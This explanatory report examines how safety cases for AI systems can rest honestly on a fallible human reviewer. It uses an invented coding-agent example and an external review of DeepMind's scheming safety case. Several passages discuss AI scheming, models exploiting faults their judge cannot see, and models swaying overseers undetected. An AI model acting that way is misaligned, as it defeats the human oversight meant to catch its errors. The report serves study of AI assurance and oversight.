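# Safety arguments that rest on an imperfect human judge

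## What a safety case is and where the human judge enters it

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft, usually before a decision such as whether to start operating, and a regulator or independent reviewer then looks for flaws. The wider term, assurance case, covers arguments of the same form about other properties, such as security. Since about 2024, AI developers and governments have taken an interest in safety cases for the most capable AI systems. Many of these arguments depend on a person who checks the system's work or whose verdicts are used to train it. Everyone involved knows that this person is sometimes wrong, which makes it difficult to write an honest argument that relies on their judgment.

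*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's example, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets out the conditions under which all this holds. Readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The developer must explain why the tests it ran and the rules it followed are sufficient, not just list them. Similarly, a developer that reports that a person reviewed every output must also show that the reviewing was good enough.

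### Where the practice comes from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In other industries, safety mostly meant following design rules, which a company could do without ever examining the safety of its system as a whole. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach. An explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in 1974 reshaped British policy on major onshore hazards. Barrell (1992), who ran the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, remarked that it often takes a major accident to prompt such a review. Offshore, that accident was the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people on a North Sea oil platform. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators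 should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations of 1992 put this and other main recommendations into law, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they prevent accidents. Most practitioners consider the method effective, while critics say it gives false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review.

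Safety cases are attractive for AI largely because they are flexible. AI systems change too quickly for detailed design rules to keep up, whereas a safety case lets the developer choose any methods that suit the system, as long as it can defend them. Writing the argument out also tends to expose weak assumptions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind brought them into their safety frameworks. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to a Chinese news account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, under these guidelines a second member of staff writes a dissent report against the safety case, and each senior leader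 who reviews the case can veto the run. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives, and such arrangements address this known weakness.

Lawmakers have gone part of the way toward requiring safety cases. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require frontier developers to report on their safeguards and on the risk that remains when they use their own models internally (Maheshwari, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Britain has no comparable framework. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

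*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for writing these cases as still nascent, and some safety engineers doubt that the AI versions should be called safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly argue for safety at the end of development, on the grounds that tests of the finished system found nothing bad. An aircraft, they say, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it did not crash in testing. An argument that relies on one reviewer at the end of the process is open to the same objection.

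### The review example as a tree of claims

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company uses an AI coding agent that submits 10,000 changes to its software each year, of which 100 (1%) contain a serious fault. One human reviewer reads every change and approves or rejects it. The company wants to argue that this arrangement is safe enough. It does not know how many changes are faulty, but knowing the figure lets the reader see where the argument goes wrong.

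Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a common notation for laying out a safety case as a tree. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, describe its parts. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation or the result of an experiment. Argument steps connect evidence to a claim, or several sub-claims to a larger claim. Goal Structuring Notation, the main alternative, uses much the same tree with different names and shapes. For example, it calls a claim a "goal".

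People most easily leave out the warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the statement that explains why the evidence or sub-claims suffice for the claim above them. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a guide to assurance for data-driven technologies, gives the example of hearing a knock and concluding that your friend is very likely at the door. The warrant is that you expect your friend at about this time, since the knock alone does not justify the conclusion. In CAE the warrant often appears as a "side-claim" drawn next to the argument step, and it needs support like any other claim.

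In words, the company's tree might look like this:

- Top claim: the agent is safe enough to use on the company's software for the coming year, meaning that its changes will not cause serious harm.
  - Warrant: the agent can cause serious harm only through a change that contains a serious fault and goes live.
  - Sub-claim A: no change goes live without the reviewer's approval.
    - Evidence: the access settings on the code repository, and the record of past changes.
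  - Sub-claim B: no change that the reviewer approves contains a serious fault.
    - Evidence: the review log, with a verdict on every change so far.
    - Warrant: the reviewer catches every serious fault.

Sub-claim A is ordinary engineering, since the right settings ensure that nothing gets round the reviewer. The top warrant would need more work in a real case, because an agent with access to a company's systems might do damage other than through the code it submits. The human judge enters at the bottom, in the warrant under sub-claim B, which authors tend not to write down. Outlines often omit side-claims for brevity. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) leaves them out of its own diagrams and notes that a real case would have to state and justify them. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI example in which the claim that a system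 poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

The company's warrant needs evidence of its own, but this is easy to miss when the case omits the warrant and reads only "a person reviewed every change, so the approved changes are sound". Bloomfield and Rushby note in passing that a team that replaces an automated code analyser with human inspection no longer has to argue that the analyser is sound, but must argue that the reviewer is effective.

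The review log cannot do that job. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite, and the log barely does. A perfect reviewer would reject all 100 faulty changes, while a reviewer who caught 80 would leave a log of 80 well-founded rejections. Since nobody at the company knows there were 100 faulty changes, both logs look like the work of a conscientious person.

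### The judge's two roles

The reviewer in this example judges what a finished system produces in use. People also judge AI systems earlier, while the developer is still training them. A person says which of the system's answers are good, the developer turns those verdicts into rewards, and training shifts the system toward whatever the person approved. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a safety case around one such scheme, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner. Their case depends on the human verdicts being reliable enough over the range of questions put to the judge. Because a model stands in for the human during training, the case also depends on the model's verdicts being close enough to the human ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the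 case to secure.

A wrong verdict does different damage in the two roles. If the reviewer approves a faulty change, that one change goes live. If a judge approves a faulty answer during training, there is no immediate harm, but the developer has rewarded whatever habit produced the answer, and the system may carry that habit into thousands of later tasks. A company can also combine the roles by feeding its reviewer's verdicts back to the agent as training data, which rewards the agent for the kinds of fault the reviewer tends to overlook.

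### Misses, false alarms and errors that repeat

A judge who can only approve or reject can err by accepting something faulty (a miss) or rejecting something sound (a false alarm). Suppose, for illustration, that the reviewer catches 80% of the serious faults and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound changes. The results for the year would then be as follows.

| | Contains a serious fault (100) | Sound (9,900) |
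|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | 20 misses | 9,405 correct approvals |
| Reviewer rejects | 80 correct rejections | 495 false alarms |

False alarms outnumber misses by about 25 to one, but the 20 misses would normally matter more in a safety argument. A false alarm takes time, because somebody has to look at the change again or the agent has to rewrite it. A miss puts a serious fault into software that people are using, and quite possibly nobody notices until it does harm. The reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. This reviewer gives the right verdict on just under 95% of changes, while someone who approved everything unread would be right on 99% and would let all 100 faults through.

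False alarms can also do harm. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a security repair leaves the vulnerability in place. A reviewer who rejected every change would have no misses, but the agent would be useless to the company, and a safety case argues that a system is safe for a particular use. In training, false alarms distort what the system learns, as misses do, because they penalise good work.

A judge's errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors vary from one verdict to the next, as when a reviewer is tired or distracted. Systematic errors recur on the same kinds of question. A reviewer who has never understood how two processes can interfere with each other will keep missing that sort of fault, however well rested. In their debate sketch, Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to roughly cancel out over the many verdicts used in training. They worry only about systematic errors,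 such as those caused by arguments that play on human biases or emotions.

That reasoning is sensible for training, but it does not carry over to review. In review, random misses average out only in the sense that their yearly total becomes fairly predictable. Each of the 20 faulty changes is still live, and correct verdicts on other changes do not remove it. In both training and review, systematic misses add the danger that a system can come to produce just the faults its judge cannot see, either because training rewarded them or because the system is working against its overseers.

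### Why neither version of the argument works

Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. An argument establishes its conclusion only if it is sound, meaning that it is valid and its premises are true.

The company's argument is valid, but its warrant, "the reviewer catches every serious fault", is false. If nothing goes live without approval, the reviewer never approves a serious fault, and only such a fault, once live, can cause serious harm, then the agent's changes will do no serious harm. But nobody reads 10,000 changes a year without missing something, so the argument doesn't prove that conclusion, even if the year passes without incident.

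If the premise is weakened to the true claim that the reviewer usually catches serious faults, the conclusion no longer follows. "Usually" covers both a reviewer who catches 51 of the 100 faults and one who catches 99, and both let at least one serious fault go live. Even a reviewer with a 99% chance of catching each fault, independently of the others, has only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of catching all 100. For a 90% chance of a year in which no serious fault goes live, the reviewer could miss only about one serious fault in a thousand.

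Bloomfield and Rushby would call the step in the first version deductive, because its premises guarantee the claim, and the step in the second inductive, because its premises support the claim without ensuring it. They want authors to use deductive steps wherever possible, because doubts then "have nowhere to hide". The company's first version shows why. Its weak point is a single sentence, and anyone who can produce one missed fault has a defeater, the field's word for a reason to doubt some part of a case. The second version is harder to attack, but mainly because "usually" commits its author to so little.

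The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues avoids both wordings and does not claim that the trained system is always right. It claims that the system's share of wrong answers stays under a stated limit, called an error bound, and that the setting can absorb that many wrong answers without unacceptable harm. Both claims could be true, and together they yield the conclusion. Whether the software company could say the same depends on how 20 serious faults a year would affect its customers, which a reviewer's skill cannot settle.

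## Handling an objection that is known to be true

The company in the review example relies on the warrant "the reviewer catches every serious fault", but nobody there would dispute the defeater that the reviewer is sometimes wrong. Safety engineers usually hope to show that a defeater is mistaken or to fix the problem it exposes. Neither is easy here, because the objection is true and even a better reviewer would sometimes be wrong.

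### Kinds of defeater

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can undermine an inference. Suppose you see a wall that looks red and conclude that it is red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false, such as the painter telling you that the wall is white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think your evidence doesn't support the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. If you learn that red lamps are shining on the wall, it may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think so.

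Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, apply rebutting and undercutting defeaters to assurance cases, along with a third kind, the undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence itself. All three can arise in the review example. If customers find a serious fault in a change that the reviewer approved, that rebuts the warrant. If the reviewer approved a change after reading only the agent's summary of it, the approval is genuine but gives little reason to think the change is sound, which is an undercutting defeater. If a colleague approved a batch of changes under the reviewer's login, the log is not evidence about the reviewer, which is an undermining defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" more broadly, for any inadequacy in the evidence, which includes most of what Goodenough and colleagues call undermining.

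The objection "the reviewer is sometimes wrong" rebuts the company's original warrant. If the warrant is weakened to "the reviewer usually catches serious faults", the objection instead undercuts the step from the warrant to sub-claim B.

### Eliminating doubts and counting them

Goodenough and colleagues base their account of confidence on eliminative induction, which Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 as a way to establish scientific theories by refuting the reasons they might be false. On this view, a successful test adds confidence only when someone can name the doubt it removes. Eliminative argumentation applies the same method to whole assurance cases. The author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, prefer to argue for safety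 directly, but they cite reports of engineers using the eliminative style successfully on real systems.

The worked example in *Eliminative Induction* concerns the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review that found an ambiguity would rebut this claim, as would logged errors by users who misread a key. The imaginary manufacturer has a review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no such errors, but there are six reasons to doubt this evidence. The experts may have reviewed an out-of-date design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, the trials too few, the users atypical, or the conditions of use atypical. The manufacturer has dealt with the first four doubts but not yet with the last two, so Goodenough and colleagues write its confidence in the claim as 4|6, read as "four out of six".

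Goodenough and colleagues say that this score is not a fraction. They call it a "Baconian probability", after Bacon, and it has little or nothing to do with the ordinary probability that the claim is true. A score of 0|6 would mean that nobody had removed any of the doubts yet, whereas an ordinary probability of zero would mean that the claim was never true. The score also gives every doubt the same weight, although untypical users might matter far more than an error in the logs. And it depends on how finely the author divides the doubts. If the manufacturer split "too few trials" into "too few by day" and "too few by night" and answered both, the score would go from 4|6 to 5|7 with no change to the keypad or the evidence. Goodenough and colleagues take little interest in the total. They care about the remaining doubts, because these explain why confidence is incomplete, and somebody can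 then decide whether each one deserves more work.

The keypad case also relies on human judges, the experts who reviewed the design. The manufacturer answers the doubt that they reviewed it badly by showing that they followed accepted practice, and in the example this needs no further support. But experts can follow accepted practice and still overlook things, just as the software company's conscientious reviewer does. A better answer would be to plant some ambiguities in a design and see how many the experts found.

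### What Assurance 2.0 does with a defeater

In Assurance 2.0 a defeater begins as a doubt, which may be as vague as a feeling that something is wrong with a step. Whoever has the doubt attaches it to the part of the argument that it concerns. Someone must then investigate, and either dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a specific objection with an argument of its own. Bloomfield and colleagues allow three outcomes:

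- Refuted: the investigation shows that the objection is false. The original argument stands, and the author can keep the exchange on file for later readers with the same worry.
- Sustained: the objection holds. The author must revise the argument, and possibly the system, until the objection no longer applies.
- Accepted as a residual doubt: the objection holds and the author leaves it in place, with a written justification that the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and its impact.

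A case is "open" if it contains an objection that has reached none of these outcomes, and nobody should rely on the top claim of an open case. Under the rules, every claim is true, false or unsupported, and a claim counts as true only if all the sub-claims and side-claims beneath it are true. An unresolved objection makes the claim it points at unsupported, whatever other evidence the claim has, and even if nobody has started to look into the objection.

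In the review example, the doubt about the reviewer leaves the warrant under sub-claim B unsupported. Sub-claim B depends on that warrant, and the top claim depends on sub-claim B, so both are unsupported too. The doubt does not affect sub-claim A, that no change goes live without the reviewer's approval, but sub-claim A cannot support the top claim alone.

Further investigation does not help when the objection is true. The warrant is then false, which leaves the claims above it unsupported but not necessarily false. If the reviewer caught everything, no serious fault would go live. Concluding that a serious fault will go live because the reviewer does not catch everything is a fallacy called "denying the antecedent", since the reviewer might, with luck, happen to miss nothing in the coming year. The company does not yet have a good argument that the system is safe, but the objection does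 not show that the system is dangerous.

When determining which claims have support, the method scores an accepted doubt as false, exactly as if somebody had refuted it, so the claims above it regain their support. An author could therefore close any case by relabelling each awkward doubt as accepted. The only protection is the written justification and a reader who checks it. In the review example, the company would be scoring as false a doubt that everyone knows to be true, so it would need a good justification.

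Bloomfield and Rushby allow this because of their standard for a finished case, "indefeasibility", which means that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They accept that some doubt always remains, so a case can meet the standard if the people making it know about the remaining doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. It fails if there may be doubts that nobody has noticed, or if somebody noticed a doubt and did nothing about it.

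### Three answers to a true objection

Since the company cannot refute the objection, it can change the claim, change the system or accept the doubt openly.

Suppose the company changes the warrant to "the reviewer lets through no more than 25 serious faults a year". The real figure is about 20, so the new warrant is probably true, and a single missed fault no longer refutes it. But sub-claim B must now allow for 25 live faults, and the top claim, that the agent's changes will not cause serious harm, follows only if the software and its users can withstand 25 serious faults. The company must also find out how many faults get through, which it cannot learn from its review log. The argument now rests on two unproven premises instead of a false one, which is an improvement because the unproven premises might be true.

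Changing the system can make the reviewer's mistakes rarer or less harmful. Suppose 30 of the 100 faulty changes would have touched the payment and login code, and the company bars the agent from that code. If the reviewer still catches 80% of serious faults, 14 a year get through instead of 20, and they are in less sensitive places. The old warrant is still false, however, because some serious faults still get through.

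A more promising change would be to stop relying on that warrant. The company could release each change to a few users first and reverse it automatically if errors rise, then argue that any serious fault the reviewer misses will be withdrawn before it does serious harm. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a similar remedy, a monitor that runs alongside the system and detects and masks the hazard that a defeater has revealed. This argument does not depend on a perfect reviewer, but it has its own defeaters. For example, a security hole may cause no errors until an attacker finds it, so the automatic check would miss it.

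The remaining option is to leave the claim and the system alone and accept the doubt. In this example that would be hard to defend. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve acceptance for flaws that are suitably insignificant, and 20 serious faults a year in live software do not sound insignificant. The company also does not know that the figure is 20, and accepting a risk of unknown size is hardly different from ignoring it. Acceptance suits the smaller doubts that the other two options leave. After measuring the reviewer on last year's changes and restricting what the agent may touch, the company might reasonably accept the doubt that next year's changes will be slightly harder to review. Most real cases probably need all three options, in roughly that order.

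Whatever the company decides, it should write down its reasons. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers and concludes that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out why they dismissed one. It proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which part of the system it affects, how severe it is, how the author answered it, what risk remains, and what event should prompt another review. The last two entries matter most for a fallible judge, because doubt about the judge can never be fully resolved. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on only two case studies, so it is too early to say whether they lead to better safety cases.

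### More particular doubts about a human judge

The objection that the reviewer is sometimes wrong is also too general to investigate, so it is better to split it into specific doubts that each need different evidence.

| Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer misses some serious faults. | Rebutting | None, if the warrant says "every". A weaker warrant needs a measured catch rate. |
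| The reviewer keeps missing one kind of fault. | Undercutting | Separate catch rates for each kind of fault. |
| The reviewer reads less carefully when changes pile up. | Undercutting | Catch rates on the busiest days, and an enforced limit on the daily load. |
| The reviewer does not understand the code well enough to judge it. | Undercutting | Trials on equally difficult changes that specialists have already checked. |
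| The agent's explanations persuade the reviewer to approve bad changes. | Undercutting | Catch rates with a misleading explanation attached, compared with none. |
| Somebody else approved changes in the reviewer's name. | Undermining | Login records. |
| The version that went live is not the version that the reviewer read. | Undermining | An automatic check that the two versions match. |
| The catch rate comes from an earlier version of the agent. | Undermining | A new measurement after each update. |
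| The company cuts back on reviewing to save money. | Undercutting | A fixed staffing level, and a rule that the safety case lapses if staffing falls below it. |

The company may be able to refute the doubts about logins and mismatched versions completely, because they may be false. Most of the others are matters of degree. Every reviewer gets worse under enough pressure, so the useful evidence is about how much worse, and the company then includes the answer in its claim as a limit or a condition. The doubt about versions comes from the keypad example. Those about workload, understanding and saving money all appear in an external review of a real AI safety case, which had much the same difficulty as the software company's.

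### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They argued that to do severe harm by scheming, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on stand-in tasks for each ability and concluded from its poor results that it could not scheme well enough to be dangerous.

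The high bar for stealth depends on DeepMind's reasoning that ordinary oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. If AI systems work under comparable oversight, only a similarly skilled model could get past it. The human judges in this argument are the colleagues and managers who would have to notice that something was wrong.

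For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid groupthink. Then they modelled the system it covered, traced ways that system could cause harm, weighed the test results, searched every step of the argument for defeaters, and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the conclusion. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review reports no reply to the criticisms, so DeepMind's side has to come from the limits it had already acknowledged.

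The reviewers list 20 defeaters and mark ten as already noted by DeepMind. Five of the ten concern oversight. A model might write code too advanced for its overseers to follow, act faster than they can respond, or have more opportunities to do harm than any employee. People might also oversee it less closely than they oversee staff, because it produces so much code or because close oversight costs money. DeepMind also said that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy, and it expected the case to hold only for the model's immediate successors over about four months.

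The reviewers' counter-case on human oversight has five grounds:

1. DeepMind does not specify the oversight. It leaves out who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, and how quickly someone could intervene or shut the model down.
2. It asserts that ordinary oversight of humans prevents severe harm, without demonstrating it.
3. AI systems differ from employees in ways that make them harder to oversee. They work faster and on a larger scale, and many copies of one model can fail in the same way at once.
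4. Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than the argument assumes, because reviewing costs money and people check less as their trust grows.
5. Human overseers fail in predictable ways, among them automation bias (too much deference to a machine's suggestions), fatigue from constant alerts, and manipulation. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

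To support the second ground, the reviewers cite incidents in which ordinary controls failed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. However, Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion threshold that the reviewers themselves chose for severe economic harm, and both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's premise is about deliberate sabotage. They still show that one bad change can pass through ordinary controls and do enormous damage, and a saboteur could submit the same change. A third incident on the reviewers' list is more relevant because it involved deliberate concealment. The French bank Société Générale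 lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 because a trader had hidden unauthorised positions from his supervisors.

The first ground seems the most damaging, because nobody can test whether oversight would stop a moderately stealthy model without knowing what the oversight consists of. The third and fourth grounds largely repeat what DeepMind had conceded, and they make the premise doubtful without showing that it is false. The reviewers claim to have shown only that DeepMind has not established the premise its argument needs, not that severe harm will occur.

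The reviewers' complaint about how DeepMind handled its own objections is harder to answer. DeepMind called these defeaters important but said the case would still hold for the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted them as residual risks, but found no estimate of their size and no explanation of why they were acceptable. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, those defeaters are still active and the top claim is unsupported. The software company could easily make the same mistake by stating in its safety case that its reviewers are fallible and then arguing as if they were not.

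The reviewers suggest repairing this premise by changing either the claim or its support. DeepMind could lower the bar for stealth, or argue that oversight of AI agents will be at least as strong as oversight of employees and support this with evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in realistic conditions. It could also limit the case to a setting with named oversight mechanisms and treat it as void wherever those are missing. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later reused parts of DeepMind's argument for a fictional robotics company, but they withdrew the oversight warrant and rewrote that part of the case.

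DeepMind deserves some allowances. The reviewers could not tell whether it had relied on the case to approve the model or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged the case by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also faulted DeepMind for departing from CAE, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had helped devise as a co-developer of Assurance 2.0. These allowances don't extend to the missing risk assessment, which anyone deciding whether to rely on the model would need, whatever notation the case used. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing the case and being unusually open about its weaknesses, and they said the gaps they found were typical of the field.

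### No list of defeaters is complete

All these methods depend on somebody thinking of the right objections. DeepMind thought of ten, and six outsiders doubled that number. More outsiders might well have found more objections. At the end of the project, the reviewers reread the doubts they had written down at the start and found several they had never followed up, such as the possibility that a model could be partly capable of scheming.

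Goodenough and colleagues concede that it is always possible to raise another doubt, and they report that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that every safety case is open to revision, however it is written. In practice, engineers stop when further doubts no longer seem credible, and a written list at least lets other people see where they stopped. This is a fair reply, but the case then depends on another fallible human judge to decide which doubts are credible, and that judge is often someone who built the system and wants to use it.

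*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends using challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. This seems to work even with little cooperation, since the DeepMind review produced ten new defeaters in about four person-months of effort. Challengers may raise more objections than a team has time to investigate, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues rank defeaters by their effect on confidence in the top claim, their effect on the logic of the case, the chance that investigation will confirm them, and the effort needed to resolve them. The reviewer's fallibility would rank high because investigation is certain to confirm it.

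Bloomfield and Rushby define a counter-case as an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. Its writer asks how the system could turn out to be unsafe, rather than checking the original argument step by step, and so may find dangers that the original never mentions. A counter-case against the software company would start from the claim "the agent's changes will cause serious harm this year" and look for the easiest way for that to happen. The harm might come from a kind of fault that the reviewer has never learned to recognise. It might also bypass the code changes altogether, which the company's top warrant rules out without evidence, and the quality of the reviewing would then be irrelevant. The company has to block every such route, because one is enough for a counter-case. DeepMind's reviewers wrote three counter-cases, against its reliance on test results, on human oversight,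 and on evidence about the product with none about the organisation behind it. These aimed to show only that the conclusion was unproven, which is less than Bloomfield and Rushby's definition requires.

Monitoring can reveal objections that nobody anticipated. Gohar and colleagues want each card for an unresolved defeater to list the events that should reopen it. DeepMind's reviewers recommend reassessing a case after a model update, a jump in capability or a change in how people use the system, and they want developers to collect reports of near misses. At the software company, any serious fault in live software that engineers trace to an approved change should reopen the argument about the reviewer. A new version of the agent should also reopen it, because the new version may make kinds of mistakes that the reviewer has not seen. But a company has to survive live faults to learn from them,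 which may be acceptable for ordinary software. For harms as severe as those in DeepMind's case, the first failure could be the catastrophe, so the developer has to find the important objections before deploying the system.

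## Replacing the false premise with one that can be true

The software company needs to replace the warrant "the reviewer catches every serious fault" with a premise that is modest enough to be true but still definite enough to reason from. It has four main ways to write this premise, and each changes the top-level conclusion its safety case can support.

| Rewrite | New premise | What the top claim becomes |
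|---|---|---|
| Error bound | The reviewer misses at most 5% of the serious faults in the year's changes. | The agent's changes will put about five serious faults a year live at most, on average, and the company's customers can absorb that many without serious harm. |
| Narrower scope | The reviewer misses at most 5% of the serious faults in changes to internal reporting tools. | The agent is safe enough to use on internal reporting tools. |
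| Comparison | A change from the agent is no more likely to put a serious fault live than a change from one of the company's programmers. | The agent is no more dangerous than present practice, change for change. |
| Named conditions | The reviewer misses at most 5% of serious faults while reading no more than 30 changes a day from the current version of the agent. | The agent is safe enough to use for as long as those limits hold. |

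### A bound on misses

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that claims may state probabilities and uncertainties, so a safety case can include an error bound like any other claim. If there are 100 faulty changes a year and the human judge misses at most 5% of them, the company should expect at most five serious faults to go live each year.

But five is an average. If the reviewer misses exactly 5% of faults, each independently of the others, more than five will get through in about 38% of years and more than nine in about 3%. A company that could not survive a sixth fault would need a miss rate closer to 2%.

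The 5% bound must also apply to the faulty changes rather than all changes. A reviewer who gave the wrong verdict on 5% of all changes would make 500 mistakes a year, which could include all 100 serious faults. Even with the right bound, the number of faulty changes that go live depends on how many the agent submits. If a new version of the agent submitted 300, the reviewer could stay within the bound and still let 15 through. Since the company does not know how many faulty changes the agent submits, it needs a second premise that limits that number.

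The replacement premise may still be false. The reviewer in this example misses 20% of serious faults, which is four times the 5% bound. The company would have to improve its reviewing or write a looser bound, and it can't tell which until it has measured the reviewer's miss rate.

Whatever figure the company chooses, it must also argue that its customers can tolerate the faults that go live. That argument may be reasonable for a reporting tool but not for a login system.

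### A narrower scope

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 changes are to internal reporting tools, and these contain 10 of the 100 serious faults. With a 5% bound, the company should expect at most one serious fault to go live in these tools every two years, and it would affect only staff. This conclusion is much easier to defend, but it does not cover the other 6,000 changes, which contain 90 of the 100 serious faults. The company has to keep the agent away from the rest of the code or write another safety case for that code.

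Barrett and colleagues list warning signs for safety cases, including that a case is coherent only because its author has narrowed the system's boundary. In their own trial on RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company, they narrowed the boundary by limiting a coding agent to the product development team. This created a new doubt, because staff in the safety and cybersecurity teams might use the agent anyway without anybody noticing.

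### A comparison with present practice

If the company adopts the standard "no worse than what we do now", it should probably compare the number of serious faults that go live each year, because customers experience the yearly total. The standard is attractive because it seems to spare the company from deciding how many faults are acceptable, but an agent can meet it per change and still let through more faults per year. Suppose the company's programmers used to submit 2,000 changes a year, of which 20 contained a serious fault, and the reviewer missed four of those. If the agent submits 10,000 changes a year with the same fault rate and the same reviewer, 20 serious faults go live, five times as many as before.

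Present practice also has to be good enough to serve as a standard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and finds arguments that rely on a comparison without stating any threshold for acceptable risk. It also points out that many developers compare their AI with human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Matching the programmers' record proves little if that record was never acceptable. RobotCorp is better placed because it already has what it considers an adequate safety case for code written by people.

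Even a fair comparison of fault rates can miss whether the faults are related. Programmers' faults might be mostly unrelated, while an agent could repeat one mistake in 50 places.

### Named conditions of use

Lee and colleagues recommend conditional claims that state the assumed context, limits of control and capabilities. Other industries already write such conditions for components. Makers of railway equipment state "safety application conditions" under the standard EN 50129, and the car industry's ISO 26262 has "assumptions of use" for parts developed without a particular vehicle in mind. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply similar conditions with their models, because a customer who buys a model does not also get the developer's oversight of it.

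Conditions can be expensive to meet. Over 250 working days, 10,000 changes come to 40 a day. A reviewer limited to 30 a day can read only 7,500 a year, so the company must hire another reviewer or leave 2,500 changes waiting.

A conditional claim can also remain true but become useless if its conditions stop holding. If the reviewer starts reading 60 changes a day, "misses at most 5% while reading no more than 30" may still be true, but it no longer supports any conclusion about the company's software. The case therefore also needs a claim, with its own evidence, that the conditions hold. The daily limit is easy to enforce. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers maintain many of the models companies use and may update them without notice, so the condition about the agent's version may be harder to enforce.

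This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's general advice that one way to answer a successful defeater is to strengthen a side condition and its evidence. If nobody has worked out the condition yet, they suggest adding a side-claim such as "something missing here" and leaving it without evidence, as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

### Statements that are false but true enough

All four rewrites replace the false premise with one that could be literally true. One could instead keep a premise that everyone knows is false, on the grounds that it is close enough to the truth. Scientists often do this, and the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends the practice in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022).

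One of Elgin's examples is the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It assumes that molecules are perfect spheres and that they don't attract one another. Neither is true, but at low pressure this makes no important difference to the relation. Elgin calls a statement like this a "felicitous falsehood". She thinks its inaccuracy is often an advantage and not just tolerable. For example, biologists sometimes represent a population as infinite, which removes the effects of chance and makes the effects of other forces easier to see.

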